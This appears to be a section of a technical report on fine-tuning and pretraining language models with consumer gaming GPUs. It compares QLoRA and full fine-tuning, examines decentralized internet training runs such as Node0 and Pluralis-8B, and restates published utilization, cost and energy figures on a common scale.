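### Whether adapters match full fine-tuning

An adapter saves memory, but it might also learn less. Rounding the frozen weights to 4 bits could reduce the model's quality, and so could restricting the adapter's correction to a low rank.

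The rounding seems to do little harm. Dettmers and colleagues trained adapters on models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, storing the frozen weights in either 4 or 16 bits. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the 4-bit versions averaged 53.1% and the 16-bit versions 53.0%. The test is less informative for the largest model, which scored 63.4% before any fine-tuning and between 61.8% and 63.9% afterwards. Because training hardly changed its score, a difference between the two methods could go undetected.

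On language tasks, QLoRA's low-rank fine-tuning matched full 16-bit fine-tuning for models with up to 3 billion parameters. The QLoRA paper acknowledges that it did not establish this for models with 33 and 65 billion.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, tested harder material by training Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics in two ways. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. Instruction tuning used repeated passes over a smaller set of questions with answers, 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. They tried many learning rates for each method. The table gives the best scores in percent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of maths problems. The LoRA scores are for rank 256, the highest they tried.

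| Training | Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, code | HumanEval | 26.3 | 22.4 |
| Continued pretraining, mathematics | GSM8K | 29.3 | 20.3 |
| Instruction tuning, code | HumanEval | 49.7 | 49.8 |
| Instruction tuning, mathematics | GSM8K | 64.2 | 63.4 |

LoRA kept up with full fine-tuning on the question sets but fell behind on raw text, and the gap widened with more text. On code, LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match what full fine-tuning had achieved with 4 billion. Biderman and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning produces weight changes with a rank 10 to 100 times that of typical adapters, which would explain why an adapter cannot match it.

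Rank mattered even in instruction tuning. On the code questions, adapters of rank 16 and 64 scored 35.8% and 41.7% after four passes through the data, well below the 49.8% for rank 256. Dettmers and colleagues had found that rank made no difference on Alpaca, a set of general instructions that probably requires less new learning than code. Similarly, Biderman and colleagues found that even low ranks matched full fine-tuning in chat quality on a general mixture of instructions.

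LoRA did have the advantage of preserving more of the model's earlier abilities, because the adapter changes the model less. After the continued pretraining on code, the LoRA model averaged 61.7% on three tests of common sense and science, compared with 54.5% for the fully fine-tuned model. The difference was small for mathematics.

Later work mostly fits this pattern. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that an adapter should have enough capacity for the small datasets that developers use after pretraining. According to chrisg777's notes on the post, LoRA suits small and medium datasets, but its performance suffers more than full fine-tuning's when batches are large. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, so equal scores on one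 test don't mean the models are equivalent. Newer kinds of adapter may close part of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Tastan's *LoFT* adjusts Adam's running averages so that the updates resemble those of full fine-tuning, and reports a substantially smaller gap.

### QDoRA

Answer.AI made its own attempt to close the gap in April 2024. *Efficient finetuning of Llama 3 with FSDP QDoRA* (Turgutlu, 2024) combined 4-bit storage with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that separates the size and direction of the weights and trains both. In plain LoRA, size and direction tend to change together. DoRA adds few trained weights.

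Turgutlu fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 10,000 or 100,000 school-level maths problems and tested it on 500 others. The scores are percentages of exact answers.

| Method | 10,000 problems | 100,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| QLoRA | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, then 4-bit storage | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| QDoRA | 17.6 | 31.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 18.2 | 26.0 |

The results are too preliminary to support the claim by Answer.AI's co-founder Jeremy Howard, in his introduction to the post, that QDoRA is as accurate as full training for continued pretraining. Training on a hundred thousand maths problems is much closer to instruction tuning than to training on the billions of tokens where LoRA fell behind. The test had 500 questions, so chance alone could account for much of QDoRA's five-point lead over full fine-tuning. Turgutlu did not tune the settings, and expects that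 full fine-tuning might score higher than QDoRA if someone did.

QLoRA's poor result is also doubtful. Turgutlu lists a learning rate of 0.00001 for most of the experiments, while Dettmers and colleagues used 0.0002, 20 times as much, for QLoRA on models of this size. QLoRA may have learned too slowly. QDoRA did well despite the low rate, which is useful in practice, but the test doesn't show how the two methods compare at their best settings.

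Answer.AI showed that a 70-billion-parameter model fits and trains on two gaming cards, but the evidence that the results are as good as those of full fine-tuning comes from comparisons on models a tenth of the size or smaller.

### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

The method is now routine. Hugging Face's *FSDP-QLoRA* documents it as a standard feature for models of up to 70 billion parameters on two 24 GB cards. Researchers still apply QLoRA to new problems, as in *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026).

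Full fine-tuning is now an alternative to adapters at this size. In 2026, SlideDP updated every weight of a 72-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s. But at 16 bytes per parameter, its training state takes about 1,150 GB, ten times the main memory that Answer.AI's system used during training.

RoundPipe also used adapters on frozen weights to fine-tune a much larger model, with 235 billion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design, on eight RTX 4090s. It stored the frozen weights in 16 bits. In 4 bits, they would have taken about 118 GB, roughly what Answer.AI's system needed for 70 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model stored in 4 bits would need about 500 GB, which a single server can provide.

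These models are harder to fine-tune quickly, because a batch of text uses nearly all the experts, so almost the whole model must be sent to the GPU. For the 235-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, the transfers for the two passes would take at least 7.4 seconds over PCIe 4.0. Each token uses only about 22 billion parameters, so a 4090 at its peak could process about 9,000 tokens in that time and would need a batch at least that large to stay busy. An ordinary 70-billion-parameter model would need fewer than 900 tokens. Alternatively, the CPU could do the experts' arithmetic in main memory, which avoids the transfers but is slower per operation.

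### Why the method cannot pretrain a model

QLoRA works because the frozen weights already contain nearly everything the model knows. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Turgutlu. By the 6ND rule, this took:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Pretraining Llama 3 70B took about 375 times the compute of Puro-2B, the largest pretraining run on gaming cards described above. Two RTX 3090s running at their 16-bit peak would need around 1,400 years to do it. Fine-tuning the same model with LoRA on 73 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 300,000 times less than pretraining. Meta's data centres therefore did almost all of the computation behind any Llama 3 model fine-tuned on a desktop.

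Pretraining starts with random weights. If a developer froze them and trained an adapter with 1% as many parameters, most of the model would stay random. Hu and colleagues point out that raising the rank brings LoRA closer to ordinary training. But the memory saving disappears well before full rank, where B and A together have twice as many weights as the square matrix they correct, and all of these need gradients and optimizer values.

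A developer could instead add each finished adapter to the main weights and start a new one, so that the corrections build up to a higher rank. But the main weights would then keep changing, and storing them in 4 bits would round away small changes. Even with a better format, LoRA saves at most a third of the arithmetic, so pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model would remain out of reach for a few cards. The results of Biderman and colleagues are also discouraging, since LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning with every additional billion tokens, even though it started from a good model.

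### What it does permit

A person with two gaming cards can fine-tune an open-weight model for a new style, format or specialty within days, for perhaps a hundred dollars in rent. The best-known early example is Guanaco, a family of chatbots that Dettmers and colleagues made with QLoRA. When GPT-4 graded answers to 80 prompts, the 65-billion-parameter version reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score at the time, and the 33-billion-parameter version 97.8%. Dettmers and colleagues warn that the margins of error are wide and that GPT-4 is a biased judge. But human raters placed both models above ChatGPT on the same prompts.

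Fine-tuning made the models better at conversation but did not add much knowledge. The 65-billion-parameter Guanaco scored 62.2% on MMLU, slightly below the original model's 63.4%, and mathematics remained its main weakness. Such a project can draw on abilities that the original developer paid for, but only if the weights have been released. For agreements on training, the release of a strong model therefore matters more than the few gaming cards that someone later uses to adapt it.

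## Training on gaming GPUs linked over the internet

Two or four gaming cards can fine-tune a large model, but they would need centuries to pretrain one. Thousands of these cards are in homes and offices with internet connections, so several groups have tried to train a single model across many sites. The main obstacle is connection speed, since a 100 Mb/s line is a thousand times slower than the InfiniBand links in the 64-card clusters.

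### The bandwidth problem

In ordinary data parallelism, every site must share its gradients after each step. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the 16-bit gradients take up 14 GB, or 112 gigabits. Sending them once over a 100 Mb/s line takes:

112,000 megabits ÷ 100 megabits per second = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

MEPipe's 64 RTX 4090s took 3.17 seconds per training step and would finish a compute-optimal run in 10 days. At 19 minutes per step, just sending the data for the same run would take more than nine years. Many home connections are even slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts typical consumer upload speeds at around 60 Mb/s.

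Pipeline parallelism sends less data but sends it constantly. The 34 MB of activations for one 4,096-token sequence would take 2.7 seconds to send on the same line. An RTX 4090 holding an eighth of the model would finish its forward pass for that sequence in about 0.06 seconds, so it would be idle nearly all the time.

### Ways to send less

One remedy is to synchronize rarely. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their accumulated changes. Epoch AI reports that sites can train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Spread over 500 steps, the 19 minutes come to 2.2 seconds per step.

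The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI interprets later experiments as showing that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, training would need six times the compute for the same result.

DiLoCo also doesn't solve the memory problem of gaming cards, because every site needs a full copy of the model. Prime Intellect, a company that organizes decentralized training, used the method for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. The run is good evidence for infrequent synchronization, since its sites computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for seven. It is not good evidence for gaming GPUs, because each copy has a training state of 160 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, and a single gaming card could not have taken part without offloading.

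Another remedy is to compress the gradients. Rounding them from 16 bits to 4 reduces the 14 GB to 3.5 GB. Sparsification can reduce the transfer further by sending only a few of the gradients, either the largest or a random selection. If a site sends 1% of them in 16 bits, the transfer takes 11 seconds, plus the time to send their positions. To limit the harm to training, the software can store what it left out and add it to later gradients, a technique called error feedback.

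In reinforcement learning, a trained model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. Remote machines can write the attempts while a central cluster updates the weights. An attempt is only text, so returning it takes a fraction of a second, and the remote machines don't have to exchange anything with each other.

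The remote machines still need new weights from time to time. For a 32-billion-parameter model in 16 bits, this is a 64 GB download, which takes 85 minutes at 100 Mb/s. The method can work despite this delay because the attempts can come from a version of the model that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect used it for INTELLECT-2, which further trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model with attempts from more than 800 machines. According to Epoch AI, those machines used four times as much compute as the ones doing the training. Epoch AI doesn't say how many of them had gaming cards, and the run did not pretrain a model, so it adds little evidence about training on gaming GPUs.

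### StellaTrain

*Accelerating Model Training in Multi-cluster Environments with Consumer-grade GPUs* (Lim, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a paper at the networking conference SIGCOMM, reports the clearest laboratory test with known GeForce cards. Its system, StellaTrain, uses data parallelism with compressed gradients. In the main test, four RTX 4090s and two RTX 3090s formed a local cluster, and four V100 data-centre cards served as a remote one. The researchers simulated the link between them by limiting its speed to match a recording of the connection between research sites in Utah and Wisconsin, which averaged 115.7 Mb/s.

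StellaTrain typically drops 97% to 99.5% of the gradients. It selects the ones it keeps in blocks of 16 neighbouring values, because a CPU fetches that many from memory at once, and the CPU then updates only the weights in those blocks. With 99% compression, this made the update 128 times as fast as an ordinary one on the CPU. Meanwhile, the GPUs continue with weights that are at most one update old. A controller adjusts the compression and the batch size as the connection speed changes.

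Lim and colleagues report that StellaTrain reached the same training loss up to 104 times as fast as PyTorch's standard data parallelism. That gap is mostly due to PyTorch's poor performance over slow connections, since it sends every gradient in full and waits for the slowest GPU. StellaTrain was 1.84 to 2.55 times as fast as the best existing system that compressed gradients and allowed for GPUs of different speeds.

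These were image models with 58 to 139 million parameters. The one language experiment fine-tuned GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on eight gaming cards over a 1 Gb/s link. Two RTX 4090s in one machine ran 17.8 iterations per second, and all eight cards ran 27.2, which Lim and colleagues count as a 53% speedup. By that count, the gain is modest for four times as many cards, even allowing for the slower models among the six added.

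Every model in these tests fitted on a single GPU. Lim and colleagues believe that offloading would let StellaTrain handle models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but they did not test this. StellaTrain also cannot recover when a machine fails.

### Node0

Pluralis Research, a decentralized training company, has attempted to train much larger models with volunteers. Its Node0 run in September 2025 split a 7.5-billion-parameter model into a pipeline, so each participant needed to hold only a small part. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that 303 participants contributed more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs over about three weeks. The project's instructions, in a copy of *node0*, invited anyone with a 16 GB consumer card and gave the RTX 3090 as an example. Some of the GPUs counted as consumer-grade may have been data-centre cards, though, because Snewin's example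 of a slow participant is the T4, which is a data-centre card.

Many participants had connections below 100 Mb/s. The software compressed activations about 100-fold and gradients 64-fold, but the cards in each group still had to finish exchanging gradients before every update, and this exchange often failed. When a machine dropped out, the others continued with a partial average, and in some rounds a machine combined gradients with only a tenth of its peers. The copies of each layer then diverged, so the software averaged a sample of their weights after every five updates.

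Node0 processed 36 billion tokens, and its loss followed that of a centralized comparison run. That is about five tokens per parameter, a quarter of the compute-optimal amount. The training took 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND rule. This averages about 890 TFLOP/s over three weeks, the same as eight RTX 4090s at the speed MEPipe reached. The 1,700 cards were probably not all connected at once, and many were slower than a 4090, but the comparison still shows that training used little of their capacity.

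### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis did much better the following year. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from 14 May to 23 June 2026 that trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. The company's list in *What is Agora?* gives 531.8 billion. The table compares the two runs, with FLOPs calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens (the 6ND rule).

| | Node0-7.5B | Pluralis-8B |
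|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.5 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens | 36 billion | 500 billion |
| Participants' hardware | about 1,700 GPUs | 330 machines |
| Duration | about 3 weeks | 40 days |
| Average tokens per second | about 20,000 | 145,000 |
| FLOP | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10²² |

Avraham and colleagues measured 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, more than the 6ND rule gives, probably because they counted attention and other work that the rule leaves out. By either figure, the run used more compute than Puro-2B's did, though gaming cards did only part of the work.

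#### Compressing the activations

The model had seven pipeline stages. Each machine held one stage, and several machines held the same stage. Programs called trainers, which don't need a GPU, sent each piece of the batch through one machine per stage. They gave more work to faster machines and avoided any that had stopped responding.

In a model with a width of 5,120, the activations for one sequence take up 671 megabits in 32-bit form, which takes more than three seconds to send over a 200 Mb/s line. Pluralis reduced the amount of data sent by building compression into the model. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, which is a list of numbers for each token. Pluralis restricted these additions to a small set of directions shared by all layers, so the running total also stays within those directions, apart from a fixed part that every machine can calculate for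 itself. Each machine sends only the position along each direction, which is about a hundredth of the original data, and the next machine rebuilds the activations exactly.

No information is lost in transmission, but the model is more constrained than an ordinary one because its layers can change the running total in fewer ways. Avraham and colleagues found no harm from this constraint in smaller tests.

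This kind of compression should also work better as models grow. Epoch AI points out that doubling a model's width doubles the activations but roughly quadruples the arithmetic, so a slow connection delays a large model less than a small one.

#### Averaging weights in the background

Node0's machines had to wait for gradients before every update. Gradients change sharply from step to step, so a late one is of little use. Pluralis-8B's machines instead exchanged weights, which change slowly. Each machine updated its own copy of a stage without waiting, and at regular intervals the machines holding the same stage averaged a small random sample of their weights.

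One block of the model has about 310 million weights, or 10 gigabits, which would take around 50 seconds to send at 200 Mb/s. A 5% sample would take 2.5 seconds. The exchange ran in the background and could last as long as five updates. When it finished, each machine added to its current weights the difference between the average and the weights it had when the exchange began, which preserved the updates it had made in the meantime.

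Machines joined the run 669 times and left 607 times, yet its loss stayed close to that of a centralized run. In separate tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training suffered only when less than about 85% of the machines' data reached the averaging rounds. After testing different networks, Pluralis required a connection of at least 200 Mb/s and a round-trip delay of at most 80 milliseconds, which excluded some home connections.

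#### How much of the compute came from gaming cards

Avraham and colleagues describe the 330 contributed machines as predominantly consumer GPUs. This refers to the number of machines, not the amount of computing they did, and Pluralis supplied a large share of the computing itself. Only its own machines ran the first 5,000 steps. After that, it alone ran the first and last stages, with 8 and 16 machines, and it ran four machines in each of the five middle stages.

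On 19 May, five days into the run, Pluralis's dashboard showed the company supplying 92% of the computing capacity and contributors 8%. It listed 61 machines with a combined 16-bit peak of 28,420 TFLOP/s, an average of 466 per machine. An RTX 5090 has a peak of 209.5 TFLOP/s. Unless many of the machines had several cards, most of Pluralis's own hardware must have been faster than any gaming GPU.

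The contributors' share grew later. Avraham and colleagues report a sustained speed of about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens per second for each TFLOP/s of peak capacity, which implies a total peak capacity of around 40,000 TFLOP/s. If Pluralis's remaining 44 machines were as fast as the average on 19 May, they provided about half of that capacity. Gaming cards probably provided only part of the rest, because Pluralis says its runs also include machines rented from cloud providers. The aggregator backlist's *Pluralis is training an open model on consumer GPUs* mentions RTX 4090s and 5090s alongside L40S and RTX 6000-class products, which are server and workstation cards.

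The run reached 63% of the efficiency of a centralized H100 cluster, measured as tokens per unit of peak computing capacity. This is impressive for machines connected over the internet, but the figure covers the whole mix of machines and could be lower for gaming cards in homes. The run's 170,000 tokens per second is about 8,800 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, which about 80 RTX 4090s in one room would match at MEPipe's speed.

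In September 2026, Pluralis trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens in a run it lists as a systems test. The machines passed activations directly to each other instead of through the trainers.

### Distance from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. It said the largest of these used about a thousand times less compute than the biggest known models, such as xAI's Grok 4. This implies that the biggest models used around 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 20,000 times the compute of Pluralis-8B.

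A later run, Covenant-72B, reached the upper end of Epoch AI's range. A commenter in a discussion thread, who claims to be one of its authors, says that more than 70 contributors trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which would take 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI groups the run's method with data parallelism, so each contributor would have needed enough memory for the full training state, which would fill 48 RTX 4090s. The run is therefore unlikely to have relied on ordinary gaming computers.

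The compute used in decentralized training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, because although it considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, it doesn't expect volunteers and small companies to gather enough computing power this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that speed, a hundred-day run would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the training compute of the previous generation of frontier models.

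### One owner with several sites

A state or company that spread its own gaming cards over several sites would have an easier task than Pluralis. It could buy identical cards, keep them running and rent fast lines between the sites, and it would not have to check strangers' software. It could also keep using libraries such as NCCL, whereas Pluralis had to rewrite the standard communication routines because these libraries assume that one organization controls every machine.

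The owner could also put a whole cluster at each site, with fast links inside it, and synchronize the sites rarely. Suppose two sites each had 64 RTX 4090s, trained a 7-billion-parameter model at MEPipe's speed, and synchronized every 500 steps. They would compute for about 26 minutes between exchanges. Without compression or overlap, exchanging 14 GB would add 19 minutes over a 100 Mb/s line but less than two minutes at 1 Gb/s. With only a few sites, DiLoCo should reduce the model's quality only slightly.

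Running one pipeline across the sites would be harder. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (Zhang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model whose GPUs compute for 50 milliseconds and then take 1.2 seconds to send 30 MB at 200 Mb/s. The GPUs would be idle 96% of the time. Sending the data in 50 milliseconds would require a 4.8 Gb/s line, which an organization could rent but few volunteers have.

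There is some evidence that companies already train across sites. *Di-PS*, a system for training language models on several separate clusters, is in production use. In controlled tests, it was up to 4.67 times as fast as methods that make all the clusters wait for each other. But none of the experiments described here joined several large clusters of gaming cards, so the estimate for two sites combines a 100-step speed test with results from other hardware.

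In the volunteer runs, an 8.6-billion-parameter model learned despite slow connections, mixed hardware and constant departures, so these problems are unlikely to stop a better-organized owner from training a model of that size. The runs provide no evidence about models ten or a hundred times larger, or about how an owner would obtain and power the cards. They also don't show whether dispersed sites would be harder for inspectors to find, which is a separate problem for verification.

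## Utilization figures on a common scale

Published utilization figures for gaming cards range from 35% to 85%, but much of this spread comes from how researchers calculate them. Sun and colleagues report 35% for a 13-billion-parameter model on 64 RTX 4090s, and Luo, Cui and colleagues report about 73% for Puro-2B on 24 RTX 5090s. When measured against comparable peak throughput, the two systems have almost equal utilization.

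### The choice of peak

A GeForce card has more than one stated peak. For 16-bit arithmetic, the RTX 4090's is 330.3 TFLOP/s with 16-bit sums and 165.2 with 32-bit sums. Sun and colleagues measured 116 TFLOP/s per card:

116 / 330.3 ≈ 35%

116 / 165.2 ≈ 70%

The tests used 32-bit sums, which NVIDIA's gaming cards run at half speed, so no software could have pushed the cards past 165.2 TFLOP/s. Measured against that limit, the published utilization of 35% becomes 70%, which shows how well the software used the cards. NVIDIA does not halve the A100's speed for 32-bit sums, and the A100s in the same tests reached 221 of 312 TFLOP/s, or 71%. Comparing the published 35% with this 71% would wrongly suggest that slow links and small memory halved the gaming cluster's speed.

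The 35% figure still helps estimate what faster arithmetic might add, but none of the experiments described here trained a model with 16-bit sums.

The same problem affects the RTX 3090. Yuan and colleagues list its peak as 142 TFLOP/s, which assumes 16-bit sums. Their software trained a 14-billion-parameter model on it at 30.2 TFLOP/s, which is 21% of the listed peak but 42% of the 71.2 TFLOP/s available with 32-bit sums. On an A6000, a workstation card that runs at full speed with 32-bit sums, they reached 56.8 of 154.8 TFLOP/s, or 37%.

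Other researchers already use the lower peak. *Asuka-FM* (2026), which describes training an image model on one RTX 4090, reports 84.2 TFLOP/s as 51% utilization, which implies a peak of 165.2 TFLOP/s. Its figure of 26.9% for an A40 implies the same peak. NVIDIA lists 149.7 TFLOP/s for that card, which would give 29.7%.

### Runs that mix 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic

A run that mixes number formats has no single peak. Puro-2B's 238 TFLOP/s per card would be 114% of the RTX 5090's 16-bit peak. Luo, Cui and colleagues therefore calculate how fast a perfectly busy card could do the same mixture of work. The card does 72% of the operations in 8 bits, at up to 419 TFLOP/s, and 28% in 16 bits, at up to 209.5:

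1 / (0.72 / 419 + 0.28 / 209.5) ≈ 327 TFLOP/s

The first phase reached 73% of this weighted peak. By the same measure, the second phase reached 59%, with 192 TFLOP/s on each of 96 cards.

Schultheis and Alistarh use the same method for LLMQ, whose 8-bit MFU on gaming cards ranges from 51% to 70%. They list the 4090's 16-bit peak as 165.2 TFLOP/s but don't print its 8-bit peak, for which NVIDIA has published both 330.3 and 660.6. Their operation counts settle which one they used. Their 7-billion-parameter model needs 39.2 billion 8-bit operations and 3.9 billion 16-bit operations per token, and one card processes 4,300 tokens per second. With the lower peak, this gives:

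4,300 × (39.2 × 10⁹ / (330.3 × 10¹²) + 3.9 × 10⁹ / (165.2 × 10¹²)) ≈ 61%

This matches the published MFU, whereas the higher peak would give 36%. LLMQ's figures are therefore on the same scale as Puro-2B's.

On this scale, MFU can fall when training gets faster. With a 32-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s, switching LLMQ from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic raised speed by 54% but lowered MFU from 65% to 51%, because the peak speed used to calculate MFU rose even more. Lowman, Costello and colleagues (2025) at Lambda, a GPU rental company, point out in *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques to boost your training efficiency* that there is no commonly adopted definition of MFU for mixed precision, and they report only TFLOP/s for mixed-precision runs.

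### What counts as useful work

MFU doesn't count the work of recomputing activations, which lowers LLMQ's figures for larger models but not MEPipe's. LLMQ still reached 80% when training a 3-billion-parameter model in 16 bits on one 4090. It can exceed the 75% maximum for full recomputation because it recomputes only as much as memory requires. The card may also have run faster than the clock speed used to calculate NVIDIA's stated peak.

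Researchers also count attention differently. Lowman and colleagues use this formula:

FLOP per token = 6 × (N − E) + 12 × L × h × S

Here N is the number of parameters, E the number in the input embedding, L the number of layers, h the model's width and S the sequence length. The second term counts attention as if every token were compared with every other in the sequence. But a language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so efficient software does about half that work.

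Sun and colleagues' step times match their 116 TFLOP/s only if they counted all the attention operations. Counting half of them would give 109 TFLOP/s, or 66% utilization instead of 70%. Puro-2B's speed in tokens per second fits the half count, so Luo, Cui and colleagues used the stricter count.

The difference grows with sequence length. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 8,192-token sequences, Lowman and colleagues calculate an MFU of 54%. Attention makes up 22% of the operations they count, and counting only half of it would lower the MFU to about 48%.

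### Averages, medians and best cases

The figures also cover different periods. MEPipe averages the last ten of 100 steps, LLMQ reports results from the fastest settings for each model, and Puro-2B reports the median over a run that lasted days. None of the figures includes time when the cluster was stopped.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes training on NVIDIA's B300 data-centre GPUs, shows how much MFU can depend on which steps are averaged. Pretraining reached 21% MFU in steady operation but averaged 18% over all executed steps, because the system ran slowly after each restart. The same relative loss would reduce MEPipe's 70% to 60%.

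### The results side by side

The common peak in this table is the card's peak with 32-bit accumulation, weighted where a run mixed 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The speeds use each group's own method of counting attention, except those for Merak and LLMQ's 32-billion-parameter model, which come from the 6ND rule. The last two rows are data-centre runs. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) also uses the Llama 3.1 range shown here as a realistic range for H100s.

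| Run | Cards | Parameters | TFLOP/s per card | Published MFU | MFU on common peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merak | 8 RTX 3090s | 2.5 billion | 15 | not given | 21% |
| MegaTrain | 1 RTX 3090 | 14 billion | 30 | not given | 42% |
| LLMQ, 8-bit | 1 RTX 4090 | 7 billion | 185 | 61% | 61% |
| LLMQ, 8-bit | 4 RTX 4090s | 32 billion | 163 | 51% | 51% |
| LLMQ, 16-bit | 4 RTX 4090s | 32 billion | 106 | 65% | 64% |
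| MEPipe | 64 RTX 4090s | 7 billion | 112 | not given | 68% |
| MEPipe | 64 RTX 4090s | 13 billion | 116 | 35% | 70% |
| MEPipe | 64 RTX 4090s | 34 billion | 102 | not given | 61% |
| MEPipe's comparison | 32 A100s | 13 billion | 221 | not given | 71% |
| MEPipe's comparison | 32 A100s | 34 billion | 214 | not given | 69% |
| Puro-2B, first phase | 24 RTX 5090s | 2 billion | 238 | 73% | 73% |
| Puro-2B, second phase | 96 RTX 5090s | 2 billion | 192 | not given | 59% |
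| Llama 3.1 | H100s | 405 billion | 376–425 | 38–43% | 38–43% |
| Lambda's test | 16 B200s | 70 billion | 1,130 | 50% | 50% |

With recent software, clusters of up to about a hundred gaming cards made good use of their available speed. The two 3090 results are lower, but one run used 2022 software and the other used a single card that had to fetch the model from main memory.

The cards' small memory and slow links limit them more as the model grows. When the model grew from 13 to 34 billion parameters, the 4090s lost 12% of their speed and the A100s only 3%. On a single 4090, LLMQ's 16-bit MFU fell from 81% with 1.5 billion parameters to 59% with 14 billion.

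Adding cards also lowered utilization. Puro-2B's fell 14 percentage points between 24 and 96 cards. In MEPipe's imitation of a 2,048-card cluster, each card ran about 23% slower, which corresponds to an MFU of about 54%. The mixed machines that trained Pluralis-8B over the internet reached about 22% by the 6ND rule.

### Why data-centre runs often have lower MFU

The H100 and B200 runs in the table have lower MFU than most of the 4090 and 5090 runs, but each H100 or B200 does much more work. One B200 in Lambda's test matched nearly ten of MEPipe's 4090s.

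A slower processor is easier to keep busy. According to Schultheis and Alistarh, an H100 can perform about 300 operations at 16-bit precision in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory, compared with about 165 for a 4090. The H100 therefore waits for data more often. The same is true among gaming cards. LLMQ reached 70% MFU with a 7-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5060 Ti and 61% on a 4090, which has about three times the arithmetic speed but the same PCIe bandwidth.

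Some stated peaks also cannot be reached in practice. The H100s used for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, averaged 558 TFLOP/s. That is 56% of the official peak but 70% of 794.5 TFLOP/s, an estimate of the fastest matrix multiplication an H100 can achieve. LLMQ's L40S server cards, which probably hit heat or power limits, reached only 29% MFU with the 32-billion-parameter model in 8 bits, compared with 51% for the 4090s.

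Data-centre hardware doesn't guarantee high utilization either. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on language models for Turkish law, reports median utilization of 18.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model on H100s. The gaming results are respectable by comparison, but much of their high MFU comes from the GPUs' low peak throughput, which is the denominator in MFU.

### Cost per FLOP

Utilization affects the cost per achieved TFLOP/s, but hardware price affects it more. At Sun and colleagues' server prices, each 4090 costs $3,750 and each A100 costs $18,750, including the card's share of the server. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 4090 costs $32 per achieved TFLOP/s and the A100 costs $85, so the 4090 is 2.6 times as cost-effective. For the 34-billion-parameter model, it is 2.4 times as cost-effective.

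Electricity costs reduce this advantage. If the cards run at their rated power for five years and electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, 10²¹ FLOP cost about $310 on the 4090s and $590 on the A100s, a ratio of 1.9.

The cost gap to a newer data-centre card depends on whether the user rents or buys the card. At Luo, Cui and colleagues' rate of $0.31 an hour, 10²¹ FLOP cost about $360 in Puro-2B's first phase and $450 in its second. *AquiLLM* (2026) lists H100 rental prices in September 2026 at $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialist providers and $7 to $11 from the largest cloud companies. An H100 running at 558 TFLOP/s would cost $1,000 to $1,740 per 10²¹ FLOP at the specialist prices, roughly two to five times as much as the 5090s. However, the $0.31 rate is an ownership cost, and Puro-2B was trained mostly in 8-bit arithmetic.

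The gap is smaller for someone buying the GPUs. Schultheis and Alistarh price an H100 at $30,000 and a 4090 at $2,000. With the purchase price spread over five years of constant use, and electricity at the same price, 10²¹ FLOP cost about $380 on the H100 at 558 TFLOP/s and $220 on the 4090 at MEPipe's speed. These figures exclude the cost of servers and networks.

### Energy per FLOP

Gaming cards need more energy for the same training, according to estimates that divide each card's rated power by its achieved speed and leave out CPUs and cooling.

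| Card | TFLOP/s | kWh per 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, 16-bit | 116 | 1,080 |
| RTX 5090, mostly 8-bit, 96 cards | 192 | 830 |
| RTX 5090, mostly 8-bit, 24 cards | 238 | 670 |
| A100, 16-bit | 221 | 500 |
| H100, 16-bit | 558 | 350 |

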